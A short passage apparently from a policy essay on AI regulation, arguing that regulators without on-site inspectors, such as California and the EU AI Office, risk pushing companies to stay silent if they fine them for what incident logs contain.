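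The lack of inspectors matters most. The NRC can be lenient about recorded problems partly because its staff are at the plant to notice unrecorded ones. California gets its information through a web portal, and the EU AI Office works mainly from documents. Employees, outside auditors and groups that find evidence of AI agents' activity on the public internet can make up for some of the lack of inspectors. But if a regulator demanded the log and fined companies for its contents before it had any of that help, companies would be close to the situation in the first row of the table, where the company keeps quiet.
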